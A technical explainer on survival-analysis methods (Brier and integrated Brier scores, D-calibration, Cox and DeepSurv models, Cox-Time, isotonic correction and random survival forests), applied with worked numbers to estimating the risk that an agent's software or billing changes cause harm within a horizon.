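The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for harm by the horizon and 0 otherwise. For censored data it uses the weights $w_i$ derived in the previous section:

$$BS(\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i\,(y_i - p_i)^2.$$

A lower Brier score is better. In the example with three groups, the accurate model has an expected score of 0.0324 and the model that predicts ten times the risk has 0.2164, so the Brier score reveals the error that the C-index did not.

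The Brier score is much less sensitive to a lack of discrimination when harm is rare. Predicting the average risk of 3.5% for every change gives 0.0335, hardly worse than the accurate model, although it would not block any billing changes. Most of the score comes from chance, which no model can remove. The *Brier skill score* is therefore more informative to report. It is 1 minus the ratio of the model's score to that of a reference such as the Kaplan-Meier curve. For the accurate model, it is about 3%.

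The integrated Brier score, or IBS, averages the Brier score over a period:

$$IBS = \frac{1}{t_2-t_1}\int_{t_1}^{t_2} BS(t)\,dt.$$

The integrated Brier score (IBS) reflects both calibration and discrimination, as scoring rules do in general (*When Are Scoring Rules Proper?*, 2022), so a poor value alone doesn't show which of the two is poor. Because the IBS is an average over time horizons, it can also be good when the score at the one horizon a company uses is poor. Still, *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) compared 10 methods on 49 datasets and found that choosing models by IBS consistently improved calibration.

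Both scores are proper only if $G$ is correct. Rindt and colleagues simulated data in which nine tenths of individuals were heavily censored and the rest not at all, and used a single $G$ for everyone. A false model then scored better than the true one, with a Brier score of 0.204 against 0.220 (lower is better). *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) proves that the weighted Brier score is proper if $G$ correctly reflects each individual's inputs and there is no dependent censoring. Rindt and colleagues point out that this is circular, because the company has to choose a model of censoring before it can score a model of harm.

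The log-likelihood avoids this problem. It adds $\log f(t_i)$ for each observed harm and $\log S(t_i)$ for each censored record. It is proper without an estimate of $G$, again provided there is no dependent censoring. But many survival models do not produce the density $f$ directly, so they are hard to compare on this score.

### D-calibration and X-CAL

D-calibration tests the whole curve. If a model's curves are correct, 10% of actions should cause harm while their predicted survival probability is between 1 and 0.9, another 10% while it is between 0.9 and 0.8, and so on. *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions* (2018) sorts actions into these ten bins and applies a goodness-of-fit test. A model passes if the p-value is above 0.05.

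A censored action's time of harm is unknown, so the test divides the action among the bins it could still fall into. Suppose observation of an action ends when its predicted survival is 0.85. The action adds $0.05/0.85 = 0.06$ to the bin from 0.8 to 0.9, and $0.10/0.85 = 0.12$ to each of the eight lower bins. This spreads heavily censored data almost evenly across the bins whatever the model predicts, so the test has little power.

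A model can pass D-calibration without distinguishing between actions. *Conformalized Survival Distributions* (2024) gives the example of the Kaplan-Meier curve, which is well calibrated but the same for everyone. Errors can also cancel out, for instance if a model overestimates the risk of one agent's changes and underestimates another's. The p-value also depends on the amount of data, so on a large dataset a model can fail because of errors too small to affect any decision.

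The size of the error is often more useful than the p-value. Summed over the bins, it is

$$\sum_{k}\bigl(\text{share of actions in bin } k - \text{width of bin } k\bigr)^2.$$

If one bin holds 12% of actions, another 8% and the rest 10% each, the error is 0.0008. A neural network cannot be trained on this quantity directly, because a bin's share changes in jumps as predictions move. Goldstein, Han and colleagues (2021), in *X-CAL*, replaced the yes-or-no membership of a bin from $a$ to $b$ with the smooth function

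$$\sigma\bigl(\gamma\,(u-a)(b-u)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $u$ is the predicted probability of harm by the time harm occurred. With their setting of $\gamma = 10{,}000$, the function is almost exactly 1 in the middle of a bin, 0.5 at its edge and almost 0 in the middle of the next bin. X-CAL adds the resulting error, computed on batches of data, to the usual training loss. A multiplier sets how much calibration counts. On simulated, image-based, hospital and brain-cancer data, it improved D-calibration without a large loss in C-index or likelihood.

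### Error in days

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average gap between the predicted and actual time of harm, usually with the median of the predicted curve as the prediction. It is easy to understand, but censored actions have no known time of harm. Leaving them out biases the result. Qi, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *An Effective Meaningful Way to Evaluate Survival Models*, instead give each one a pseudo-observation $e_i$, calculated as in the previous section but from the mean time to harm. The error is then

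$$\text{MAE-PO} = \frac{\sum_i \omega_i\,|e_i - \hat t_i|}{\sum_i \omega_i}.$$

Here $\hat t_i$ is the predicted time. An observed harm is scored at its actual time and has weight 1. A censored action has weight $1 - S(t_i)$, where $S$ is the Kaplan-Meier survival curve, so actions censored early count for less.

For change B, the pseudo-observation is 82 days if we count time only up to day 121, where the curve ends, and the weight is 0.125. A model that predicted 60 days for B would have an error of 22 days, counted at an eighth of the usual weight.

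Qi and colleagues tested six ways of estimating the MAE on real datasets with artificial censoring, where they knew the true times, and found this one the most suitable in many situations. But the measure uses only one point on each curve, so it can't be used to check whether the probabilities are right. It is also poorly suited to rare harms, whose median times can fall far beyond the company's data. For example, a billing change with a 90-day risk of 8% and a constant hazard has a median time to harm of about 750 days.

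### An audit of three published models

In July 2026, da Silva and Alvares tested how much a C-index can leave out. They rebuilt published models of hard-drive failure, default on peer-to-peer loans and users leaving online forums. None of the original papers had reported calibration or a proper score.

The hard-drive model was a Cox model with a reported C-index of 0.958, and the rebuilt version reached 0.9595. It nevertheless failed D-calibration, with a p-value of about $10^{-136}$, and it underestimated risk at all three horizons that the auditors checked:

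| Months | Mean predicted risk | Observed risk | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.0313 | 0.0430 | 0.0117 |
| 24 | 0.0829 | 0.0963 | 0.0134 |
| 36 | 0.1241 | 0.1455 | 0.0214 |

The tiny p-value mostly reflects the size of the dataset, nearly 18,000 drives, so the differences between predicted and observed failures are more informative. At 12 months, 37% more drives failed than the model predicted, which would matter for a threshold of a few per cent. No drive was censored before these horizons, so censoring weights cannot explain the gap. But the auditors added the horizon check after seeing their main results, and they measured calibration on the same data used to fit the model. They could not test calibration on new data because the refitted model did not converge.

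The C-index of 0.9595 is open to some doubt, because it was 0.868 with Uno's weights and because the rebuilt model used sensor readings from each drive's last observed day. Those readings, which include hours of use, partly reveal how long the drive lasted, and nobody would have them at time zero.

The auditors had preregistered five hypotheses, meaning that they fixed them in writing before examining the test data. Two were not confirmed:

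- **The C-index and the IBS would rank models differently.** They did so for the two loan models, where the one with the higher C-index (0.656 against 0.650) had the worse IBS (0.547 against 0.481). With only two models to compare, the test could not rule out chance. Both IBS values are poor, since predicting 50% for every loan at all times would score 0.25 with correct weights.
- **The hard-drive model's C-index would depend heavily on a small set of sensor readings.** Removing any single reading lowered it by less than the preregistered 0.03. In an additional test, removing three readings related to age and use together lowered it to 0.868.

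The failed D-calibration test confirmed a third hypothesis. A fourth hypothesis was that treating early repayment as censoring would overstate loan defaults. This held only on a literal reading of the protocol, which required a clear bias in three of five credit ratings. The data had seven ratings, and three of them showed a clear bias.

The fifth hypothesis was that prediction error would grow with the horizon even though the C-index looked acceptable. One forum model's Brier score rose from 0.163 at 12 months to 0.194 at 36 months, which confirmed the hypothesis. But the score of a single Kaplan-Meier curve for all users also rose, from 0.189 to 0.226. The model's score was 14% lower than the curve's at 12 months and 15% lower at 36, so the model did no worse relative to the curve at the later horizon, where outcomes were harder to predict.

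## The Cox model and DeepSurv

The hard-drive model in da Silva and Alvares's audit was a Cox model, which belongs to what Chen calls perhaps the most widely used family of survival models. Cox (1972), in *Regression Models and Life-Tables*, wrote the hazard as an unknown function of time multiplied by a function of the inputs. In its usual form, the hazard of an action with inputs $x$ is

$$h(t\mid x) = h_0(t)\,\exp(\beta^\top x).$$

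The *baseline hazard* $h_0(t)$ depends only on time, and all actions share it. It can rise, fall or jump in any way. The score $\beta^\top x$ is calculated from the action alone, by multiplying each input by a coefficient and adding up the results. The exponential of the score is the action's *relative risk*. If the input "edits billing code" has a coefficient of 0.69, a change that edits billing code has twice the hazard of an otherwise identical change, because $e^{0.69}$ is about 2. Under the model's assumption of *proportional hazards*, this ratio is the same on day 1 as on day 80.

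### The partial likelihood

The full likelihood of the records includes the baseline hazard, so maximising it would mean estimating a whole unknown function along with the coefficients. Cox found a way to estimate the coefficients alone. Suppose that one action causes harm on day $t$. Write $r_j$ for the relative risk of action $j$, and $R(t)$ for the set of actions still at risk just before $t$. The probability that the harm came from action $i$, and not from another action at risk, is

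$$\frac{h_0(t)\,r_i}{\sum_{j\in R(t)} h_0(t)\,r_j} = \frac{r_i}{\sum_{j\in R(t)} r_j}.$$

The baseline hazard cancels because it is the same for every action on that day. The *partial likelihood* is the product of these fractions over all observed harms, and the fitted coefficients are the ones that maximise it. Here are four invented actions:

| Action | Relative risk | Days observed | End of record |
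|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | harm |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | censored |
| 3 | 2 | 9 | harm |
| 4 | 1 | 30 | censored |

On day 3 all four actions are at risk and their relative risks add up to 8, so the fraction for action 1 is 4/8. On day 9 only actions 3 and 4 remain, and the fraction for action 3 is 2/3. The partial likelihood is $4/8 \times 2/3$, or 1/3. If the model gave all four actions the same risk, the partial likelihood would be $1/4 \times 1/2$, or 1/8, so the unequal relative risks fit these records better.

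A censored action never appears in a numerator, but it counts in the denominator for as long as the company observes it. Action 2 is in the denominator on day 3 but not on day 9. Deleting its record would change the day-3 fraction to 4/7. If the company had instead observed action 2 without harm until day 10, the day-9 fraction would be 2/4.

This treatment of unfinished records needs no estimate of $G$, the probability of remaining under observation. Dependent censoring still biases the result.

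The partial likelihood depends only on the order of the dates. Moving the harm of action 3 from day 9 to day 29 would leave it at 1/3. Chen points out that training on it amounts to training a model to rank actions, since it increases when the action that caused harm earlier gets a higher score.

The method was controversial at first because the fractions come from overlapping sets of actions, so their product is not the probability of any single set of observations. According to Reid's *On Partial Likelihood*, Cox called this product a conditional likelihood in 1972, other statisticians questioned that in the published discussion, and Cox renamed it "partial likelihood" in 1975. Later proofs showed that in large samples, no method can estimate the coefficients more precisely without knowing the baseline.

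### The Breslow estimate

To predict a 90-day risk, the company also needs the baseline. Norman Breslow proposed an estimate of it in the discussion of Cox's paper. At each observed harm, the cumulative baseline hazard rises by 1 divided by the total relative risk of the actions still at risk:

$$\hat H_0(t)=\sum_{\text{harms at } t_i\le t}\frac{1}{\sum_{j\in R(t_i)} r_j},\qquad \hat S(t\mid x)=\exp\bigl(-\hat H_0(t)\,r(x)\bigr).$$

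For the four actions, $\hat H_0$ rises by 1/8 on day 3 and by 1/3 on day 9, to 0.458. The survival probabilities are then:

| Relative risk | No harm by day 3 | No harm by day 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.16 |

Maximizing the full likelihood gives the same estimate. If the cumulative baseline hazard jumps by $\lambda_i$ at each harm, and $R_i$ is the total relative risk at that time, the full likelihood is the product of the terms $\lambda_i r_i e^{-\lambda_i R_i}$. Each term is largest when $\lambda_i = 1/R_i$. Substituting that value turns each term into $r_i/R_i$ times a constant, so the product is proportional to the partial likelihood.

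The predicted cumulative hazards of the training records therefore always add up to the number of harms. For the four actions they are 0.5, 0.125, 0.917 and 0.458, which add up to 2. A Cox model matches the total in its training data even if its scores are useless, so the match is not evidence that its predictions for individual actions are calibrated.

If every relative risk is 1, the formula divides the number of harms by the number of actions at risk each time a harm occurs, then adds up the results. The resulting curve is close to the Kaplan-Meier curve. The formula gives a 90-day risk of 56% for the eight changes in the first section, compared with 61% from Kaplan-Meier. The gap is smaller when more actions are at risk.

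The estimated curve stays flat after the last observed harm. Software may therefore return a "90-day survival probability" for the four actions, although nobody observed any of them beyond day 30. That probability assumes no harm after day 9.

A Cox model can predict the 90-day risk of the newly released agent from the second section, which weighting could not do. During its 45 days of follow-up, the new agent causes harm at the same rate as the old one, so the fitted hazard ratio is 1. The old agent's records supply the baseline from day 46 to day 90, and the model correctly predicts a risk of 20%. The company is relying entirely on the assumption of proportional hazards, because it has no evidence about the new agent's risk after day 45.

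### Inputs that change over time

The inputs can change over time. Breslow and Day, in a text from the International Agency for Research on Cancer, write the Cox model with exposures $x(t)$ that can vary continuously. The partial likelihood then uses the current inputs of every action at risk at each harm. If the company switches action 4 on for all customers on day 6, and this raises its relative risk from 1 to 4, the day-3 fraction is still 4/8, but the day-9 fraction falls from 2/3 to 2/6.

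The audited hard-drive model should have used its sensor readings in this way, with each day's readings entering only that day's comparison.

Time-varying inputs are less useful to a harm evaluator that has to predict at time zero. To compute a 90-day curve, the evaluator would need the next 90 days of traffic and configuration, so the company would have to forecast these or assume a scenario.

### Where proportional hazards fails

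Suppose the company merges 100 checkout changes and 100 invoicing changes on 1 April. Twenty of the checkout changes are faulty, and customers notice on day 1. Twenty of the invoicing changes are also faulty, but the faulty code runs only in the quarterly billing run on 30 June, which is day 90. A Cox model with the kind of change as its only input gives checkout changes a relative risk of 1.12 compared with invoicing changes. Its predictions are as follows:

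| Probability of an incident | Checkout, true | Checkout, predicted | Invoicing, true | Invoicing, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By day 30 | 20% | 10% | 0% | 9% |
| By day 90 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 18% |

The 90-day predictions are nearly right, but the 30-day predictions are wrong for both groups because the model assumes proportional hazards, meaning that the ratio between the groups' hazards stays constant over time. Under this assumption, every survival curve is a power of the same baseline curve, so two curves can never cross, and one cannot drop early while the other drops late.

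The result also depends on when the company exports its records. An export on day 60 would contain 20 checkout incidents and no invoicing incidents. Even with purely administrative censoring, the partial likelihood would then keep increasing as the ratio grew, and the fitted model would predict no harm from invoicing changes.

The usual test of proportional hazards uses *Schoenfeld residuals*. At each harm, the residual is the input of the action responsible minus the average input of all actions at risk, weighted by relative risk. Fitting the model makes these residuals add up to zero over the whole dataset, but if hazards are proportional, they should also show no trend over time. With checkout coded as 1 and invoicing as 0, the residual is +0.47 for each incident on day 1 and −0.47 for each incident on day 90, a clear trend.

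Another test adds the product of an input and time, such as $x \cdot t$ or $x \cdot \log t$, to the model and checks whether its coefficient differs from zero. As with D-calibration, the p-value depends on the amount of data, so a plot of the residuals is more informative than the p-value. Neither test can detect a departure from proportional hazards that happens after follow-up ends. In an analysis run on day 60, all the incidents would lie on day 1, so there would be no trend to find.

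If the company knows which groups differ, it can give each group its own baseline and share the other coefficients across groups. This *stratified* Cox model compares an action only with others in its group. If actions 1 and 2 were checkout changes and actions 3 and 4 were invoicing changes, the day-3 fraction would be 4/5 instead of 4/8. Among the 200 changes, the checkout curve would correctly drop on day 1 and the invoicing curve on day 90. But each group needs enough harms to estimate its baseline. A separate group for the new agent would have no curve after day 45.

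### DeepSurv

Katzman, Shaham and colleagues (2018), in *DeepSurv*, kept the partial likelihood but replaced the linear score with the output $g(x)$ of a neural network. David Faraggi and Richard Simon had tried this in 1995 with a single hidden layer of two or three nodes, and later studies found no improvement over the ordinary Cox model. DeepSurv minimises

$$-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{\text{harms } i}\Bigl(g(x_i)-\log\sum_{j\in R(t_i)} e^{g(x_j)}\Bigr)+\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

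where $m$ is the number of observed harms and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The last term penalises large weights. The networks in the original experiments were small, with one to three hidden layers of 4 to 48 nodes each.

DeepSurv's network can learn nonlinear effects and interactions from the data. For example, a database change might be dangerous only if it has no rollback script. A linear score can represent this only if someone adds the combination as an input. However, DeepSurv has no coefficients that the company can read as fixed hazard ratios.

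DeepSurv gives each action one score for all times and uses the Breslow estimate for its curves, so it still assumes proportional hazards. If it were trained on the 200 checkout and invoicing changes with the same single input, it would produce the same ratio of 1.12 and the same wrong 30-day predictions.

Katzman and colleagues compared DeepSurv with a linear Cox model and a random survival forest on simulated and medical data. The table gives their C-indices:

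| Dataset | Linear Cox | DeepSurv | Random survival forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, linear score | 0.779 | 0.778 | 0.758 |
| Simulated, bell-shaped score | 0.487 | 0.652 | 0.627 |
| Heart attack patients (WHAS) | 0.816 | 0.867 | 0.893 |
| Seriously ill hospital patients (SUPPORT) | 0.583 | 0.619 | 0.619 |
| Breast cancer (METABRIC) | 0.632 | 0.654 | 0.620 |
| Breast cancer (Rotterdam, tested on a German trial) | 0.659 | 0.676 | 0.648 |

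The two simulations each had 4,000 training records and ten inputs, only two of which affected the true score. DeepSurv ranked as well as the linear Cox model when the true score was linear. When the score peaked in the middle of the two inputs' range, the Cox model did no better than guessing, while DeepSurv recovered the shape. On the real datasets, DeepSurv's concordance index was 0.02 to 0.05 higher than the Cox model's.

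Kvamme, Borgan and Scheel found in *Time-to-Event Prediction with Neural Networks and Cox Regression* (2019) that the heart attack dataset contains several copies of some patients' records. A random split can put copies of the same record in both the training and the test data, which favours flexible models. The DeepSurv paper gives the share of simulated records that ended in an event as 50% in its main text and 90% in its appendix, so it is unclear how much censoring the simulations tested.

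For the linear simulation, the DeepSurv paper also reports a mean squared error of 20.5 for the linear model's score, against 0.19 for DeepSurv's. Predicting zero for everyone would give an error of only 1.67, so the linear model's large error is more likely due to a mismatch in scale than to a bad fit. The paper measured predictive accuracy only with the C-index, and calibration results for this kind of model come from later benchmarks.

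DeepSurv can also compare two ways of handling the same case. Katzman and colleagues computed each patient's score with and without hormone treatment and recommended the option with the lower hazard. In the German trial, patients whose actual treatment matched the recommendation had a median survival of 40.1 months, compared with 31.8 months for the others. A company could compare staged and immediate releases in the same way. But if engineers choose staged releases for changes they already distrust, the scores may wrongly suggest that staging causes harm.

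### Training in batches

The sum in DeepSurv's loss runs over every action at risk, which can be nearly the whole dataset. If the inputs are long transcripts or images, they may not fit in memory at once. The common solution is to draw a random batch and treat it as the whole dataset. If a batch contains only actions 1 and 3 from the table of four, the day-3 fraction is 4/6 instead of 4/8. The day-9 fraction is 2/2 because no other action in the batch is still at risk, so the network learns nothing from it.

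The average of such batch losses is not the full partial likelihood, but Zeng, Tang and colleagues (2024) proved in *Mini-batch Estimation for Deep Cox Models* that the score minimizing it approaches the true score as the dataset grows, for any fixed batch size of at least two. For a linear score, they also showed that doubling the batch size makes the estimates more precise, with diminishing returns. Drawing new batches at each step gives more precise estimates than reusing a fixed division, which never compares actions in different batches. These results apply to the best possible network, which training may not find.

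Small batches are wasteful when harm is rare. If 1% of actions cause harm, about half of all random batches of 64 actions contain no harm and so provide no information about the ranking.

Kvamme and colleagues avoid this by starting from the harms. For each one, they sample a few other actions from the full risk set, often just one. With a single sampled action $j$, the loss for harm $i$ is

$$\log\bigl(1+\exp[g(x_j)-g(x_i)]\bigr).$$

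Two equal scores give a loss of 0.69, while relative risks of 4 and 1 in the right order give 0.22. In simulations with a linear score, the coefficients were slightly smaller than those of an ordinary Cox model when there were 100 records, but agreed well with them when there were 10,000.

### Cox-Time

Kvamme and colleagues used this sampling to remove proportional hazards. Their Cox-Time model makes time an input to the network:

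$$h(t\mid x)=h_0(t)\,\exp\bigl(g(t,x)\bigr).$$

If trained on the 200 changes, the model could give checkout changes a high score on day 1 and a low score on day 90. When a harm occurs, the loss compares the actions' scores at that time. Any part of $g$ that depends only on time cancels in this comparison, so the model still needs a Breslow baseline.

Cox-Time's extra flexibility requires more computation. An action's DeepSurv score is the same at all times, so it can be computed once and used in every comparison. Cox-Time needs a new score for each action at the time of each harm, and the number of scores would grow with the square of the dataset's size if the loss used full risk sets. Making a prediction with Cox-Time also requires running the network at many time points.

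Kvamme and colleagues trained Cox-Time on nearly 1.8 million records from the music service KKBox to predict when customers would leave, and it learned patterns much like the quarterly billing run. They then grouped the predicted curves. One group, with 3% of the test customers, had a curve that dropped sharply around day 400. Most of these customers had paid in advance for 411 days. A model with proportional hazards could give them such a drop only by giving everyone else a drop on the same day.

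Cox-Time had the best integrated Brier score on this dataset, 0.107, against 0.111 and 0.119 for two networks that assume proportional hazards. It did worse than the proportional networks on a smaller dataset of 6,524 people, 70% of them censored, scoring 0.102 against their 0.092 and 0.093. Dropping the proportional-hazards assumption can therefore make predictions worse when the assumption is roughly true. Cox-Time also would not have warned the company about invoicing changes on day 60, before any of them had failed.

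### Isotonic survival regression

A less drastic remedy is to keep a trained Cox network's ranking and correct its probabilities afterwards. *Isotonic Survival Regression* (Jain, Zhang and Bates, 2026) does this with isotonic regression, which fits survival probabilities as closely as possible to the observed outcomes without letting them rise with the risk score. Suppose four actions, in order of rising risk score, have the outcomes 1, 0, 1 and 0, where 1 means no harm by day 90. The method averages the two middle values, because survival would otherwise rise from the second action to the third, and returns 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

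For censored data, the procedure has three steps:

1. Train the Cox network and a model of censoring on one part of the data, and set another part aside for calibration.
2. For every calibration action $i$ and every time $t$, compute an estimate of the survival outcome, called a pseudo-outcome.
3. Fit a surface to the pseudo-outcomes that never rises with time or with the risk score, and read new predictions from it.

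The pseudo-outcome starts from the network's prediction and corrects it by the difference between observed and expected harm:

$$\tilde S_i(t)=\hat S(t\mid x_i)-\sum_{u\le t}\frac{\hat S(t\mid x_i)}{\hat S(u\mid x_i)\,\hat G(u\mid x_i)}\bigl(N_i(u)-A_i(u)\,\hat h(u\mid x_i)\bigr).$$

Here $N_i(u)$ is 1 if action $i$ causes an observed harm at time $u$, and $A_i(u)$ is 1 if the action is still at risk then. Without censoring, the formula gives exactly 0 if an action caused harm by $t$ and 1 if it did not. With censoring, the network's prediction helps fill in the missing part of a record. Jain and colleagues proved that the pseudo-outcomes are correct on average if either the survival model or the censoring model is correct, provided there is no dependent censoring.

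The corrected curves no longer have to be powers of one baseline. With enough calibration data, the method would correct the predictions for the 200 changes, because checkout changes are at least as risky as invoicing changes at every time. It would not fully correct them if 30 invoicing changes had failed instead of 20. The Cox model would then rank invoicing changes as riskier overall, and the method cannot reverse that ranking for early times. The corrected 30-day risk would therefore be 10% for both groups.

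Jain and colleagues first tested the method on six simulated settings, starting from a linear Cox model and using 5,000 records per setting for fitting and calibration combined. The method clearly improved the integrated Brier score in three settings and made little difference in the other three.

The next experiment tested predictions of how long patients would live without their cancer getting worse. It used data from about 10,000 patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas, with 60% for training, 20% for calibration and 20% for testing. One network made predictions from the text of pathology reports and the other from gene activity. Calibration error here is the average gap between the predicted and observed distributions, a continuous version of the D-calibration error.

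| Data and method | Calibration error | Integrated Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Pathology text, Cox network | 0.0665 | 0.184 |
| Pathology text, after correction | 0.0538 | 0.182 |
| Gene activity, Cox network | 0.0371 | 0.154 |
| Gene activity, after correction | 0.0345 | 0.152 |

Calibration error fell by 19% for the pathology text and by 7% for gene activity. The differences in Brier score are smaller than the uncertainty the paper reports for each score. A simpler version of the method, which used only uncensored records and weighted them by $1/G$, made calibration worse on both datasets, with errors of 0.0761 and 0.0698.

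The improvement came mostly from the late part of the curves. The error in predicting the time by which 90% of similar patients would have had the event fell by 13% for pathology text and 6% for gene activity. The error for the time by which 10% would have had it changed by less than 1%. A company that blocks changes with a 90-day risk above a few per cent depends on that early part of the curve, where there was almost no gain in these experiments.

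## Random survival forests

A random survival forest sorts past actions into small groups and estimates a separate curve for each group, so it does not need the Cox model's assumption of proportional hazards. In *Random survival forests* (2008), Ishwaran, Kogalur and colleagues built the method on Leo Breiman's random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

A *decision tree* starts with all its training actions in one *node* and divides them with a yes-or-no question about an input, such as "does the change edit more than 200 lines?" It then divides each new node in the same way. The nodes where it stops are its *leaves*. The full algorithm has five steps:

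1. For each tree, draw a *bootstrap sample*, which has as many records as the training data but is drawn at random with replacement. Some records appear several times, and about 37% don't appear at all.
2. At each node, pick a few inputs at random, often the square root of the total number. Try the possible cut points on each, and keep the split that best separates the two sides' times to harm.
3. Continue until a further split would leave a node with fewer than a minimum number of distinct harm times.
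4. Estimate a cumulative hazard from the records in each leaf.
5. For a new action, find its leaf in every tree and average the cumulative hazards.

The random draws in the first two steps make the trees differ, so that averaging cancels out many of their individual errors.

### The log-rank split

The usual measure of separation is the *log-rank statistic*. At each time a harm occurred, it compares the harms in the left-hand node with the number expected if both sides had the same hazard:

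$$L=\frac{\sum_t\left(d_{t,L}-Y_{t,L}\,\frac{d_t}{Y_t}\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_t Y_{t,L}\,(Y_t-Y_{t,L})\,\frac{Y_t-d_t}{Y_t-1}\,\frac{d_t}{Y_t^2}}}.$$

Here $d_t$ is the number of harms at time $t$, $Y_t$ is the number of actions at risk, and the subscript $L$ marks counts in the left-hand node. The tree uses the split whose statistic is furthest from zero.

Suppose a node contains ten actions. One caused harm on day 5 and another on day 20. Three were censored on day 12, meaning their records end then without harm. The other five were still harmless after day 20. A question about database access splits the ten evenly, with both harmful actions and one of the three censored actions on the left.

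| Day | At risk | At risk on the left | Harms on the left | Expected on the left | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The left side has two harms where one was expected, so $L = 1/\sqrt{0.5}$, or 1.41.

As in the Kaplan-Meier estimate, censored actions count as at risk until their records end. If all three censored actions had been on the right, $L$ would be only 1.21. The right side would then have had just two actions at risk on day 20, so the absence of harm there would be weaker evidence of safety.

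### The cumulative hazard in a leaf

Now suppose the tree stops here and the ten actions form a leaf. The *Nelson-Aalen estimate* of the cumulative hazard adds up the number of harms divided by the number at risk:

$$\hat H(20)=\frac{1}{10}+\frac{1}{6}=0.267,\qquad \hat S(20)=e^{-0.267}\approx 0.77.$$

This is the Breslow estimate from the previous section with every relative risk set to 1. The Kaplan-Meier estimate for the same leaf is 0.75.

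The three censored actions are in the first denominator but not the second.

If three trees give a new action cumulative hazards of 0.267, 0.100 and 0.400 at day 20, their average is 0.256 and the predicted survival probability is again 0.77. Ishwaran and colleagues rank actions by the sum of each action's cumulative hazards at the observed times of all the training records. This sum is the expected number of harms if every training action were like the one being ranked.

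In a forest of 1,000 trees, about 370 never used a given record. Averaging only those trees' predictions gives the record's *out-of-bag* prediction, so the company can estimate the forest's error without setting data aside. However, each record comes from the same agents and months as the records used to train those trees, so a good out-of-bag result doesn't show that the forest will work on a new agent.

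### The original experiments

Ishwaran and colleagues compared random survival forests with Cox regression on 11 datasets, mostly medical. Three of these were copies of a breast cancer dataset with 10, 50 or 100 pure noise inputs added. Each forest had 1,000 trees. They measured error as 1 minus the C-index, using 100 bootstrap samples per dataset.

Forests with log-rank or standardised log-rank splits had the lowest error on nearly all the datasets. Cox regression became steadily worse as the number of noise inputs grew, while the forests remained stable. A faster splitting rule that tried one random cut point per input also did well throughout. A regression forest that handled censoring with IPCW did well when almost every record ended in death but poorly on the prostate and oesophageal cancer data, where more records were censored.

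The researchers also measured each input's importance. Wherever a tree split on the input, they sent out-of-bag records left or right at random and noted how much the error rose. For the number of cancerous lymph nodes, the error rose by 0.037 in the original breast cancer data and by 0.042 after they added 100 noise inputs. The average change for a noise input was 0.001.

Forests can also find interactions that nobody specified. In records from 15,586 heart bypass patients, a forest predicted the highest five-year survival at a body mass index of about 25 and lower survival above and below that, but this pattern was much weaker in patients with healthy kidneys.

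The method can fill in missing inputs by drawing values from other records in the same node. In a liver disease dataset with 5% of values missing, the out-of-bag error was 0.170 and the error on separate test data was 0.174. With half the values missing, the out-of-bag error was 0.204, which overestimated the test error of 0.155. Repeating the procedure five times reduced the gap, with an out-of-bag error of 0.156 and a test error of 0.161. All these errors are based on the C-index, so the experiments did not test calibration.

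### Censoring within a leaf

The estimate in a leaf assumes that actions no longer under observation have the same later risk as those still observed in that leaf. Because a leaf pools actions with different inputs, this assumption can fail even when censoring is unrelated to harm among actions with identical inputs. *Cure-Fraction Random Survival Forests* (Ramos, Osses and Sinha, 2026) makes the same point about Kaplan-Meier estimates within nodes.

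Suppose a leaf contains 100 database changes with a monthly hazard of 20% and 100 text edits with a monthly hazard of 2%. The company has followed the text edits for two months but the database changes, which are more recent, for only one. In the first month, 22 of the 200 changes cause harm. In the second month, only the 98 remaining text edits are at risk, and about two of them cause harm. The leaf's estimate of the two-month risk is 12%, while the true average is 20%.

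Splitting the leaf by kind of change would remove this error, but censoring can also lead the tree to choose the wrong split. In *Consistency of survival tree and forest models*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2017) simulated 1,000 records with three inputs, one of which had the strongest effect on the event. When censoring did not depend on the inputs, the log-rank rule chose the strongest input in 97.8% of runs. When censoring depended on another input correlated with the strongest one, the rule chose the strongest in only 28.1% of runs.

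The proposed remedy is to weight the records by $1/G$ when comparing the two sides of a split. In two simulations where censoring depended on the inputs, this weighting reduced the squared error of the predicted survival curves by about 7% and 12%. Weighting only the leaf estimates made almost no difference, because the trees had already grouped the records badly.

### Leaves with few or no harms

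A leaf with no harms has a cumulative hazard of zero, so it predicts that harm is impossible. The original algorithm prevents this by requiring a minimum number of harms per leaf, but the standard R package requires a minimum number of records instead, according to *Unbiased split variable selection for random survival forests* (Wright, Dankowski and Ziegler, 2016). If 1% of actions cause harm, a random group of 15 actions contains no harm with probability 86%. Averaging over trees helps, but an action whose leaf has no harms in every tree still gets a predicted risk of zero.

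Requiring a minimum number of harms per leaf makes the groups coarser. Suppose the company has 10,000 actions with 100 harms and requires three harms per leaf. A bootstrap sample contains about 63 different harms, so a tree can have at most about 21 leaves. A group of 20 changes with a 10% risk would cause about two harms, which is too few for a leaf. The trees would have to pool this group with safer changes, so the forest would underestimate its risk.

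*Balanced Random Survival Forests for Extremely Unbalanced, Right Censored Data* (Afrin, Illangovan and colleagues, 2018) reports that in medical data where as few as 2% to 10% of records end in death, forests underestimate the hazard of patients who die and overestimate that of survivors. Adding synthetic records of deaths to the training data reduced prediction error across six datasets by an average of 55% compared with the next best method. However, adding synthetic harms also raises the share of harmful actions in the training data, which can make the forest's predicted risks too high.

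### Where the curve goes flat

The leaf of ten actions predicts no risk before day 5 and no additional risk after day 20. A forest's average curve is smoother, but it also goes flat after the last harm in any of the leaves it averages.

This affects the newly released agent from the earlier sections, which has only 45 days of follow-up. A leaf with only that agent's actions would give a 90-day risk of about 10.6% instead of the true 20%. The Cox model predicted 20% by using the old agent's baseline after day 45. A forest can use the old agent's records only in leaves that contain both agents.

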